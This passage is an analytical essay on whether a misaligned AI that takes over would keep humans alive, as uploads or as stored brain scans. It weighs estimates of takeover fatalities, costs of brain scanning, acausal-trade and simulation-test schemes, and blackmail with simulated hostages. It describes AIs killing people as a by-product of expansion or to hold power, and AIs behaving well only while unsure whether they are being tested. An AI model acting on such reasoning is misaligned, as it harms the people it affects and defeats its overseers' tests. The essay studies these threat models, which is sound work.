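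Bostrom's reasons why posthumans might not want to run ancestor simulations count equally against keeping people in order to run them now and then. Posthumans might ban the simulations because of the suffering inside them. They might already know so much that the simulations would have negligible scientific value, and for entertainment they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their own reward centres. For *i* to be close to zero, though, nearly every posthuman civilisation would have to reach the same conclusion, as would nearly every individual in it with the means to run a simulation privately. Bostrom inferred that such societies would be very different from ours. None of these reasons applies to a snapshot that stays in storage, which doesn't suffer or use processing time.

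Successors' lack of interest in ancestor simulations would make little difference to most of us, however, because such a simulation need not contain anyone who ever lived. Bostrom's fraction counts anyone with experiences of our general kind, including invented people. Posthuman historians could fill a simulated London of 1850 with two million invented Londoners and learn what they wanted to know about cholera or the price of bread. To include a particular Londoner, they would need a scan of her brain, which nobody made, or a far more accurate reconstruction than her surviving traces would allow. Likewise, if we are simulated ourselves, somebody's descendants have recreated a period of their past, but the people who first lived through it could all be dead.

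## The cost of keeping people, and the estimates built on it

A weak wish to preserve people could be enough if acting on it took almost none of a successor's resources. Christiano relied on this point in his argument with Soares, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has since based a set of probability estimates on it. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) considers what share of the people now alive would die if misaligned AIs took over. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Like Soares, he thinks an AI with no reason to preserve humans would kill them, probably as a by-product of industry on a scale that could boil the oceans. But he thinks a very slight reason would often prevent this.

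### What a delay costs

Keeping people alive would burden the AIs most at the start, when they would have to hold back their industry while they built shelters and moved people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Providing food, energy and living space would be a smaller burden. He expects the AIs to end up with whole galaxies, so even a star for humans to live around would be negligible by comparison.

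Delay reduces the resources that can be reached, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of range. Greenblatt doesn't give a calculation, but a rough one supports him. A ship leaving today at nearly light speed could eventually reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. That distance shrinks by about one light year for each year of delay. Because volume is proportional to the cube of distance, a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable volume, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion.

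An AI could use more or fewer resources than this. Leaving the Earth habitable and doing more of its building in space would delay it the longest. In the comments on his post, Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be under three years, which comes to about half a billionth. Shelters on a ruined Earth would take fewer resources. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as uploads, his word for emulations, would take the fewest, which he thinks might be about a trillionth.

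The last figure looks too low. A trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days, in which the AI would have to find, collect and scan eight billion people. Greenblatt himself wrote in the comments that the delays for shelters and for scanning "seem comparable". If so, an AI would save little by keeping people as emulations rather than in bodies.

An AI might not preserve humans even if doing so took very few of its resources, and Greenblatt lists three ways this could happen. An impatient AI might feel that a month's delay lost it much more than a millionth of what it wanted. AIs racing one another might fall too far behind if they stopped to build shelters. Or an AI might have a slight wish to keep humans and never get round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do well at tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work,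 though he thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better. One commenter added that the AI would need more resources if it cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as humans, since it would then have whole ecosystems to rescue.

### Storing and scanning eight billion people

Storing records of everyone would take an advanced successor few resources under almost any assumption. If a usable record of one brain takes 10¹⁵ bytes, or a thousand terabytes, then eight billion people take 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. That allows one to ten bytes for each of a brain's roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons. Hard disks cost about $11 per terabyte in 2023, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), so the archive would cost $88 trillion, not far below what the world produces in a year. But at the density Moravec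 assumed, 100 atoms per bit, the same archive in silicon would weigh about 300 kilograms.

A cautious keeper might not trust any theory about which details of a brain matter, and might keep the raw images instead. To map a brain's wiring, laboratories fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that the data can reach exabyte scale, around 10¹⁸ bytes, even for a small mammal. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so the images would take up about 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes for one person and 1.9 × 10³¹ for everyone. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* estimates that the disks for one human brain's raw images would cost $2.26 billion, which implies about a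 tenth as much data. Even the larger archive, over two million times the size of the first one, would weigh about 720,000 tonnes at Moravec's density, roughly as much as two loaded supertankers or one part in eight quadrillion of the Earth's mass.

Making the scans is far more expensive. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse's brain, with its 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. People would then have to check the software's tracing of the neurons, which would cost $7–21 billion. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) scales the Wellcome figures up by volume and estimates $20–59 trillion for one human brain. At the lower price, scanning everyone would take more than a billion years of the world's economic output. Each person's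 scan would also take about 240,000 microscope-years, so scanning everyone within a year would require some two quadrillion microscopes.

The price of mapping brains is falling, and most of the money in the mouse estimate pays for human checking, which AIs could do instead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original map of a worm's nervous system cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the figure heading toward $1 by 2030. Even then, one human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost nearly $100 billion. An AI that had just taken over could not scan everyone by these methods, though an AI with the industry of a whole solar system might do so easily.

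In the meantime, the AI would have to keep people alive or preserve their brains. Fixing a brain chemically should be far easier than imaging it, so an AI in a hurry could kill people, store the fixed tissue and scan it centuries later. The difficulty of scanning therefore protects living people only from an AI that wants the scans soon, or that doubts whether fixed tissue retains everything the AI needs. Present scanning methods also destroy the brain, so an AI that used them would have to choose, for each person, between scanning them and keeping them alive.

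### From a small motive to a death toll

Greenblatt begins his estimate with deaths from industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85 percent. The motive could be kindness of the sort Christiano described, or compensation from other powerful beings who care about humans. He then puts the chance that a small motive fails, through impatience, racing or neglect, at about 20 percent. The chance that the motive exists and succeeds is therefore 0.85 times 0.8, or 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.

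He also allows a 30 percent chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which would probably override the reasons for failure. This lowers the 20 percent to perhaps 15, and 0.85 × 0.85 gives 72 percent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which slightly improves humans' chances. His final estimate is a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. On average, about 30 percent of people die this way. Extinction accounts for 15 points, other cases in which a large share die for 7, and cases in which fewer die for about another 7.

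Two other possible causes of death have little to do with the resources needed to keep people alive. AIs might want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, perhaps because training left them with an odd preference about humans. Greenblatt gives this an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. AIs might also kill people to seize power or hold on to it. If expansion hasn't already caused extinction, he expects this to kill 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone.

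The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25 percent, which he rounds up to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly 26 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. So he estimates that, given a takeover, there is a 25 percent chance of extinction, and about half of all living people die in expectation.

A way to keep people using few resources lowers only the first of these risks, as Greenblatt acknowledges. His relatively low figure for deaths during the takeover rests partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule. He replied that mass killing can also provoke a stronger response, and gave *AI 2027* as an example. By the time the AIs in that story kill nearly everyone, the killing makes almost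 no difference to their prospects of takeover, and killing people earlier would only have added risk. Those AIs killed people for being in the way, so people might have survived if the AIs had waited a month.

The cases in which billions die and the rest survive are less plausible. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and an AI that cared too little to prevent the heating might also care too little to spare a population at war with it. If so, it is more likely that either a few people or nearly everyone would die.

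The totals also depend heavily on the 85 percent estimate. One reader of Redwood Research's copy of the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 percent, counting the hope of trade. Replacing 85 percent with 12.5, the midpoint of that range, and keeping the 15 percent failure rate lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from 72 percent to 11 percent.

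Greenblatt has since become somewhat less optimistic himself. In the comments he gives about a 35 percent chance that AIs care enough in their own right to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. He gives a 75 percent chance that trade would motivate them to use as much, if they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, almost exactly his original figure. But he agrees that the motives are correlated, and the conditions may well fail. He now puts the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 percent.

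### Who counts as dead

These figures also depend on what Greenblatt means by death. He counts people as dead if an AI scans and emulates them without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. They might object to the uploading itself or to what happens to them afterwards. He also counts people as dead if the AI changes them, without informed consent, into extremely different people. Extinction means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

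The same events can therefore produce quite different death totals. Suppose that half of the people who survive in Greenblatt's estimate survive only as uploads that the AI made without asking. If all of them would accept this on reflection, expected deaths stay at 50 percent. If none would, expected deaths rise to 75 percent. Greenblatt doesn't think the definition changes his numbers much, because he expects AIs that want to keep people alive to keep many of them in bodies.

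One commenter who argued with him thought the definition mattered more and described a case it handles badly. An AI could manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a shelter with some fixed standard of living, and life as an upload that is a thousand times richer. On reflection, most people would choose to become uploads, but the commenter found the consent ambiguous at best.

Another commenter asked about uploads that the AI makes and then leaves paused, which would take fewer resources than running them and be effectively the same as death. Greenblatt agreed that a paused upload counts as dead if nobody ever unpauses it. He expected such cases to be rare, because running some uploads takes so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would do so. By this standard, the people in the memory bank of *AI 2027* are dead if nobody ever revives them, and in 2035 it is too early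 to tell whether anyone will. The 300-year limit raises a further problem, because the first revival might come in year 400.

The 25 percent chance of extinction therefore includes futures in which the AI keeps a detailed snapshot of every person but runs none of them. On Greenblatt's figures, the chance that a successor keeps human beings in some form is at least 75 percent. It could be a good deal higher, but much of the increase would come from futures in which people exist only as stored snapshots.

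### Why a slight share can still be too much

Greenblatt infers that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. A commenter on his notes called this inference a fallacy. If preserving the Earth takes a billionth of the reachable universe, that may be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, with which an AI could do a great deal.

The commenter compared the AI to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. This person spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside one percent for apples. Even a shopper who likes some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, which would exclude apples if they ranked tenth. By the same reasoning, an AI would keep humans only if it wanted variety, or if each additional galaxy were worth less to it than the one before. The commenter thought Greenblatt had the burden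 of proof backwards, because small motives would have no effect by default and would matter only in a mind with a special mechanism for acting on them.

Greenblatt replied that the shopper has a slight preference, whereas he uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that share could achieve. He accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans, since it would have no reason to favour the creatures that were using the matter first. But people often care about more than final arrangements. He wrote that even relatively utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

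Let *c* be the share of all resources an AI would give up by sparing humans, and *N* the number of galaxies within reach. An AI that sets aside a fixed share for humans spares them whenever that share is larger than *c*. An AI that values every galaxy equally spares them only if it values humanity more than *c* × *N* galaxies. If *N* is 20 billion, a month's delay would lose the second AI about 0.3 of a galaxy, so it would have to value humanity more than that. If more galaxies were within reach, the second AI would have to value humanity more to spare it, but the first AI's decision would not change.

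The reader of Redwood Research's copy imagined an AI of the second kind that would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. It loses 1 point for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes, so killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. A month's delay loses about 30 billion stars if a galaxy has a hundred billion, so on the reader's numbers this AI would accept a delay of at most about twelve minutes.

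Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes assumed that keeping one person comfortable takes about eight tonnes of matter, a hundred times their body weight. At a plausible limit of computing efficiency, that matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations in a second, as many as all existing computers could perform in about three billion years. The commenter concluded that an AI would not keep anyone outside a computer. Yet eight tonnes for each person alive is only about one part in a hundred billion of the Earth's mass. It is unclear whether an AI would care about the amount of computation it gave up or the fraction of matter it used.

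The critic who wrote about peaches thought that caring in fixed shares suited humans, and minds that work like parliaments, but was a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt said only that a superintelligence would plausibly have some preferences that don't scale with its wealth. His reply is coherent, but it makes the 85 percent estimate harder to support. Leaving trade aside, the estimate has to be the chance that an AI cares about humans in this particular way, which is lower than the chance that it cares about them at all.

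Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The AI would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it collects to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault won't send it. Commenters replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare something for the less fortunate was right. One added that humanity would be asking to keep what it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift.

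Yudkowsky explained in a later addition that he had meant only to answer people who think an AI will leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is large. Having $170 billion lets Arnault spend $77 on a cookie, but it doesn't make him want to. Yudkowsky also gave a lower estimate of the energy needed to keep humans alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together would need 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

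One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote a mock reply from a future AI called GPT-100. The AI says that if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier GPT would want one too. It adds that simulations would be just as good for its research and use far fewer resources, and that it could set them in 1999.

### Whether a cheap archive displaces living people

The mock reply raises a problem for anyone reassured by how few resources it would take to keep humans. An AI that wants to keep them must still decide in what form, and it may have less reason to let them live if they are easier to store.

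LessWrong users have argued about this several times. One participant argued that, given the resources of the cosmos, the extra resources needed to keep people physically rather than as copies are about zero. On this view, a preference strong enough to save people's brain states should also be strong enough to keep the people around, especially if they strongly prefer it. Greenblatt takes much the same view. The commenter who had questioned his definition of death disagreed, because storing people "on ice" seemed to take far fewer resources than keeping a population alive for generations. The commenter added that storage would leave the AI with more options, since it could offer the stored people to a wider range of buyers and rebuild the solar system around them later if somebody wanted that.

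An archive of scans reduces what living people are worth to the AI, so the near-zero difference in resources does not settle the matter. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to avoid losing humanity. If it could not scan anyone, it would build the shelters and accept a month's delay, which would lose it one part in 66 billion. Now suppose it can scan everyone in two days, and the scans give it 99.9 percent of what it wants from humans. Keeping the people alive as well would be worth only another trillionth of its resources to it, but would use about fourteen times that much. It would take the scans and let the people die, even though it cares about humanity as much as in the first case.

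So an AI can choose to keep an archive that takes few resources instead of living people, depending mainly on its motive. An AI moved by curiosity or an interest in history might not even need good scans, since a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet, as another commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out. An archive is much less useful to an AI that respects what people want, because most people want to go on living their lives. The claim that cost makes no difference depends on this respect and fails for an AI that wants only the information.

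The commenter who favoured storage thought even a respectful AI could reasonably decide that it knew better than people what they would want after thinking about it for a month, then scan them against their will and regard this as a kindness. If scanning were impossible, the same AI would have to admit that it was killing them. Greenblatt answered that a rule against uploading people who consider it death, unless there is no better option, seems natural enough and would take very few resources to follow.

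Timing may protect living people better than the rule does. If present methods are any guide, scanning everyone would at first take far longer than building shelters, so an AI with a modest motive of any kind might build the shelters first. By the time scanning became easy, the AI would already have incurred most of the delay. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans a whole star would, in the long run, use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources, so the AI would gain almost nothing by replacing the people in the shelters with scans. This protection fails if the AI can preserve brains quickly from the start, since it could then clear the Earth at once and scan them later.

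## Trade and simulation as reasons to keep copies

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still keep them if someone else would reward it. It might expect to meet aliens who want records of us, expect a reward from a distant civilisation that it can predict but never contact, or suspect that someone is testing it. Greenblatt's view that an AI would probably have some motive to spare people relies heavily on such possibilities. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposed a detailed scheme of rewards, which Soares, Greenblatt and others debated at length in the comments. If such rewards exist, the form in which people survive depends more on the wishes of whoever offers them than on those of the AI.

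### Selling the records

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI might sell a copy of humanity to aliens. The AI keeps records of the humans who once lived and sends out probes to harvest the energy of every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence, so the AI has a reason to trade with them instead of taking what they have. Some of these aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans in a zoo for their own purposes, which would make it debatable whether "everyone died" was technically true.

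The AI could have reason to keep copies even if it thought a sale unlikely. Even an archive of raw images of everyone's brain would weigh only about 720,000 tonnes. If the AI saw a one-in-a-million chance of exchanging it for a planet the size of the Earth, the expected return would be about eight billion times the archive's mass. Collecting everyone's brain would delay the AI's expansion, but taking a sample would avoid most of the delay. A few thousand brains, a library and a gene bank might interest a collector nearly as much as eight billion people would.

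Greenblatt offered sales to aliens as a reason to doubt that an AI would leave everyone dead. Soares replied that this outcome was rather specific, and he doubted the high probability Greenblatt seemed to give it, which Soares took to be above 50 percent. Soares also expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he said that adding this possibility to every warning about AI would be like telling people to wear seat belts and then adding that nobody can die if "anthropic immortality" is real.

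Soares is right that the zoo requires a lot to happen. The AI has to scan people, the records have to last, and aliens have to exist within reach and want humans enough to pay for them. But the AI will keep the records if it merely thinks a sale is possible, so it is much more likely to store them than to sell them. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, in which case the records might be stored for tens of millions of years before a sale.

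An AI seller has little reason to keep a living population while it waits for a buyer, since a buyer who wanted one could grow it from genomes. The fate of the snapshots depends on the buyer. Aliens studying how intelligence evolves might read them without running anyone, while kinder ones might give the people inside somewhere to live. Greenblatt pointed out that uploads can be copied for free. A kind buyer could therefore get a copy even if a buyer with stranger aims bid more, but the AI could also sell the same person to both. To prevent that, the kind buyer would have to pay for exclusive rights and trust the seller to honour them.

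### Rewards from worlds where humans succeed

In acausal trade, two agents who need not meet each do something the other wants, on condition that the other would do the same. Each checks the condition by predicting the other's decision. In Matolcsi's proposal, the agents are a misaligned AI that has taken over and humans who succeeded in aligning their own AI, and they might live in different branches of history. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, and each branch has a weight corresponding to its probability.

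The successful humans spread across the universe and use a small share of it to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, they watch whether it prevents other dangerous AIs, avoids harming people, and rewrites itself so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, it gets at most a server to run on. A real AI that cannot tell whether it is being tested would therefore give up Earth for a chance of getting ten planets.

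Matolcsi was answering a post by Soares, which argued that decision theory would not save humanity from a misaligned AI. Soares had pointed out that people with present technology couldn't build a convincing simulation, or persuade an AI to hand over half the universe by promising its simulated copies less than half. Matolcsi agreed, so he asks for one planet and offers more than one in return, taken from branches where humans have already won. Despite the word "bamboozle", he says there is no trick, because the lucky humans save the unlucky ones by giving up planets they could have filled with something good.

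Soares thought the simulations were unnecessary to the argument. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches doesn't care how often someone simulates it, only whether the deal gets it more paperclips. Let *s* be the total weight of the payers' branches relative to those where such AIs win, *f* the fraction of their resources that the payers give up, and *c* the fraction that an AI loses by sparing people. The deal is worthwhile for the AIs if

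*s* × *f* > *c*.

Greenblatt supposed that evolved life controls 1 percent of everything and would offer a millionth of its share, which makes *s* × *f* about one part in 100 million. Delaying expansion by a year loses an AI about one part in 5 billion, so the offer would be fifty times the loss. But if expanding aliens are also claiming territory, Matolcsi puts the loss as high as one part in 100 million, which the offer would barely match.

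#### What 2^-75 measures

Most of the dispute was about *s*. Someone may give humanity a 20 percent chance of aligning AI only because they don't know how hard the problem is. Almost every branch that starts from the present will fail if the problem is beyond us, and almost every branch may succeed if it isn't. So even if a well-informed person today should put the chance of success at 20 percent, it doesn't follow that humans succeed in 20 percent of branches.

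Soares illustrated the limits of help from other branches by supposing that humans would have won only if 75 quantum events, each as likely as a coin toss, had all gone differently. The branches where humans won would then have a weight of 2^-75, or about one in 4 × 10²², and survivors who handed over their entire universe would struggle to secure even one star for the humans who lost. Matolcsi at first took the figure for an estimate of humanity's chances. Soares explained that it was the threshold below which help is worth less than a star, but he did guess that the branches where the same people survive fall below it.

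Greenblatt and Matolcsi thought this guess hard to reconcile with Soares's own career. A tiny fluctuation around the time of his conception would have produced somebody else, and equally small fluctuations could presumably produce other people as useful as he is. Even if his work lowers the chance of takeover by only one in 10 billion, a few coin tosses' worth of luck would then improve humanity's chances by roughly that much, which is vastly more than 2^-75. Soares agreed that 50 years would be plenty of time for luck to change the outcome, but was unsure about branches that start from today.

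I find this persuasive only as an objection to the number.

Survivors with a weight of one in 10 billion could not compensate the AI for a year's delay even if they gave it everything they had, and a month's delay would take about a sixth of what they had. Greenblatt conceded that trade would be hard at such a weight. Survivors whose history split from ours much earlier would be more numerous, but as Soares pointed out, they would have less in common with us and many more doomed populations to rescue.

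#### What 85 percent measures

Greenblatt had a different bargain in mind, closer to insurance. In this exchange, 85 percent is his reading of how likely Soares thinks a takeover is, which is separate from Greenblatt's own 85 percent estimate of AIs' motives. The figure is a belief held before the outcome is known, and it leaves a 15 percent chance that our civilisation will avoid a takeover and be one of those that pay.

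He imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to its AI. Everyone on them badly wants to live and would give up a thousandth of their future resources to survive. Suppose they agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the AIs that took over the others, in exchange for sparing the people there. If the AIs accept, people die only if all three planets lose control, so the chance that any given planet's people survive rises from one half to seven eighths.

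The difficulty is that the winners have to keep their side of the trade after they know they have won. Soares compared the losers to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour, whom nobody would admit to an insurance pool. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten. He was relying on updateless decision theory, under which agents should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their circumstances. On this theory the winners should keep their side of the trade, and the 15 percent matters more than the weight of the branches that turned out well. But the AI has to reason in a similar way, accepting the earlier odds even if it now knows that its creators had almost no chance.

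Soares also expected failures to be correlated, because if alignment is too hard for creatures like us, most similar civilisations will fail at it too. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1 percent of them would survive, which would be enough to rescue the rest.

The winners might not feel bound by the bargain. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he feared that a million years later, with his friends safe, he would no longer think ten planets worth giving up. Wei Dai, a commenter who has since become less confident in updateless decision theory, compared this to a child's vow to spend an adult fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. That seems right about some adults, but they would be acting out of sentiment, which is probably more reliable here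 than an agreement that was never made.

Timing is also a problem, because the AI must decide during or just after the takeover whether to spare people. Greenblatt noted that it may not yet predict distant civilisations well at that point. If its early choices don't depend on what they would do, the civilisations have no reason to reward those choices.

While drafting a bet with Matolcsi, Soares gave up one of his objections. He had argued that the payers could not work out which of the countless possible AIs really existed, but he now accepted that they could wait until a nearby species was about to launch one. In that case, he said, they might as well skip the test. Instead of hiding and then paying an AI two stars for giving its creators one, they could buy the creators for one star and give the creators the other, which would again be a sale to local aliens. Soares conceded that more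 than a negligible share of such buyers might be keeping a bargain, but he still thought people should expect a future that was "weird rather than nice".

Matolcsi would offer an AI ten planets for leaving humans alone on Earth, with a deduction for each person it killed, and up to ten more for improvements that people welcomed. It would earn two for leaving at least some humans alive and free, or for killing everyone but running their uploads, provided the uploads had experiences like those of physical people. He offers nothing for snapshots that nobody runs. The numbers are invented, but if living people earn an AI five times as much as uploads, it will keep them in bodies unless doing so uses up more than four fifths of the larger reward.

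A benefactor could also preserve people without the AI's help. Habryka observed that anyone who wanted more worlds where Earth survives could simulate them directly, and Soares suggested that distant insurers might run "rescue simulations" instead of trading with the AI that did the killing. The successor would then keep nobody, and people would live on only as the benefactor's copies.

### Sparing people in case someone is watching

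In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021) tells a future AI that there are "several instrumental reasons" not to exterminate humanity. According to proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, he asks how it can be certain that it isn't in a multilevel simulation, with humans monitoring its benevolence. He also warns that alien AIs will judge whether to trust it by its past behavior. Both arguments apply even if the AI doesn't believe that anyone is watching, as long as it thinks the chance is large enough to justify the precaution.

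Take an AI that puts the chance of a test at 10 percent, and let the reward for sparing people be ten planets and the loss, if there is no test, one planet. Its expected gain from sparing them is

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 planets,

so it spares them. At 9 percent the result is slightly negative and it doesn't. The break-even point is one chance in eleven.

Delay makes the required reward much larger. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, according to a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that Matolcsi cites, so if the chance of a test is 10 percent, the reward would have to exceed 27 galaxies. Matolcsi would increase the reward to match. An AI that wanted only to survive would be much easier to persuade, because it would lose almost nothing by giving up a planet and might lose everything by failing a test.

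The calculation also assumes that any examiner would reward an AI for sparing humans. If the AI thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the examiners reward kindness and a 5 percent chance that they reward ruthlessness equally well, the two cancel and it has no reason to spare anyone. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, suggested that a victorious AI could deliberately create this balance by running its own simulations in which young AIs do well by ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that it would have to devote more resources to simulations than humanity's descendants, some of whom would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth. An AI that valued all planets equally would not give up that much to gain one. This reply is good as long as sparing people means the AI loses only one planet.

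The physicist Stephen Holler told proto.life that if the AI knew people were just code, it would have one more reason to destroy them. But Turchin's argument depends on what someone outside the simulation might do to the AI, and that person could object to the destruction even if the victims were code. Matolcsi admits a simpler problem, that the AI might not take simulations seriously even if it is shrewd about everything else. Turchin puts the chance of turning a hostile and very powerful AI friendly at only 1 percent.

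An AI that doesn't know who is watching would do best to keep people alive and free, since that would satisfy the widest range of examiners who care about humans. Snapshots would be weaker insurance, useful mainly because the AI could revive the people if an examiner appeared. Either way, the AI has a reason to preserve people only while it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. As it spreads through space, it becomes less plausible that anyone would simulate so large a world, and the AI might then scan the survivors or dispose of them. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to rewrite itself early, while it is still unsure.

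Turchin also thinks an AI preparing to meet aliens, and perhaps to fight them, would want to simulate many possible histories of civilisations, and that it could use people in these simulations. The AI would then have a reason to run people repeatedly through whatever histories it found informative, including those that end in extinction.

### Paying for people who are under threat

If a civilisation will give up resources to keep humans safe, others can gain by putting humans in danger. An AI that would otherwise have ignored its snapshots could threaten to run them in misery unless somebody traded for them. It might even create new people to use in such threats. Matolcsi acknowledged that blackmail could make acausal trade frightening, and withdrew any unconditional commitment to his own scheme until someone works out how to deal with blackmail.

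One possible way to tell a trade from a threat is to ask what the AI would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. If it would have cleared the Earth to build factories anyway, paying it to build elsewhere is an ordinary purchase. But an AI that prepares to torture people only because someone might pay it to stop is making a threat, and a policy of paying would encourage more threats. This test is clear enough in these cases, but an AI that wanted money would have reason to disguise a threat as something it planned to do anyway.

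Rewarding AIs that have taken over could also make takeover more attractive. Matolcsi tries to prevent this by promising at least as good a reward to a capable AI that chooses not to scheme and lets humans train it to share their values. He would save a copy of the AI before this training and revive the copy later. He also wants to avoid threatening AIs, and would normally let even one that failed the test keep running. Soares thought the proposal would still amount to a threat against an AI that cared about the average quality of its own experiences, because running the simulations could make it worse off. He expected a sensible AI to ignore such threats.

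Humanity's benefactors would also have to refuse blackmailers' demands when the threat was against people. Refusing discourages blackmail only if they keep refusing when the hostages are real, and those who care most about the hostages would find that hardest.

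## Precedents in human conduct and tests of present AI systems

Nobody has observed a successor, so the motives, burdens and bargains discussed so far are conjecture. But there are precedents in human conduct. Humans have long held power over other species, and often over other peoples, and they now also decide what happens to AI models once newer ones replace them. Researchers can also ask present AI systems how much they value a human life.

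### Lost, protected and frozen species

Hunters killed passenger pigeons for meat, and settlers cleared the forests. Nobody decided to exterminate the species, once perhaps the most numerous bird in North America, but the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Przewalski's horse, from the Asian steppe, also vanished from the wild, but zoos kept breeding it and conservationists later returned some to the wild. The northern white rhino may soon exist only as frozen cells. Lab Manager's *The Frozen Zoo* (2016) reported three living animals, and cells from twelve in a tissue bank in San Diego. The last male died in 2018.

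That bank, the Frozen Zoo, keeps living cells in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C. Its owner, the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, has stored cells from over 11,500 individual animals of 1,337 species, almost twice as many animals as live in its two parks. On its page *Frozen Zoo 50th Anniversary*, the alliance calls this "genetic insurance" in case a species disappears. Collaborators have cloned a black-footed ferret and two Przewalski's horses from frozen skin cells the alliance gave them. In August 2026 the alliance announced a project with Species360 to link the samples to the medical and care records in Species360's database of zoo animals.

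The collection averages fewer than nine animals per species. A successor that applied the same policy to humans would keep cells from about nine people. The policy suits its purpose because a few unrelated animals carry much of a species' genetic variety. But it does nothing for the animal that supplied the skin, so the bank is a precedent for keeping an archive of genomes and records rather than snapshots of everyone.

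Wildlife reserves are a closer precedent for preserving a living population, and in one way they are encouraging. A rhino reserve takes land that farmers could use, whereas leaving humans the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources a spacefaring AI could reach. But the people who protect species are mostly not the people who destroy them. When conservation succeeds, it is because both groups live in the same society and the protectors can win votes or buy land. A successor made up of many AIs with different goals might include some protectors, but if it were a single AI that didn't care about us, nobody could overrule it.

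### Beings that nobody has a use for

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, draws a more hopeful lesson from animals. It argues that species tend to die out where preserving them takes substantial resources, and that the animals people treat worst, such as those in factory farms, suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to keep them in bad conditions. If it had even slight goodwill, it would let them live as well as their small share of resources allowed. The post compares this with how people would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were completely safe and took almost no resources. Humanity would still permanently lose the rest of the universe and any chance of growing into the AIs' equal.

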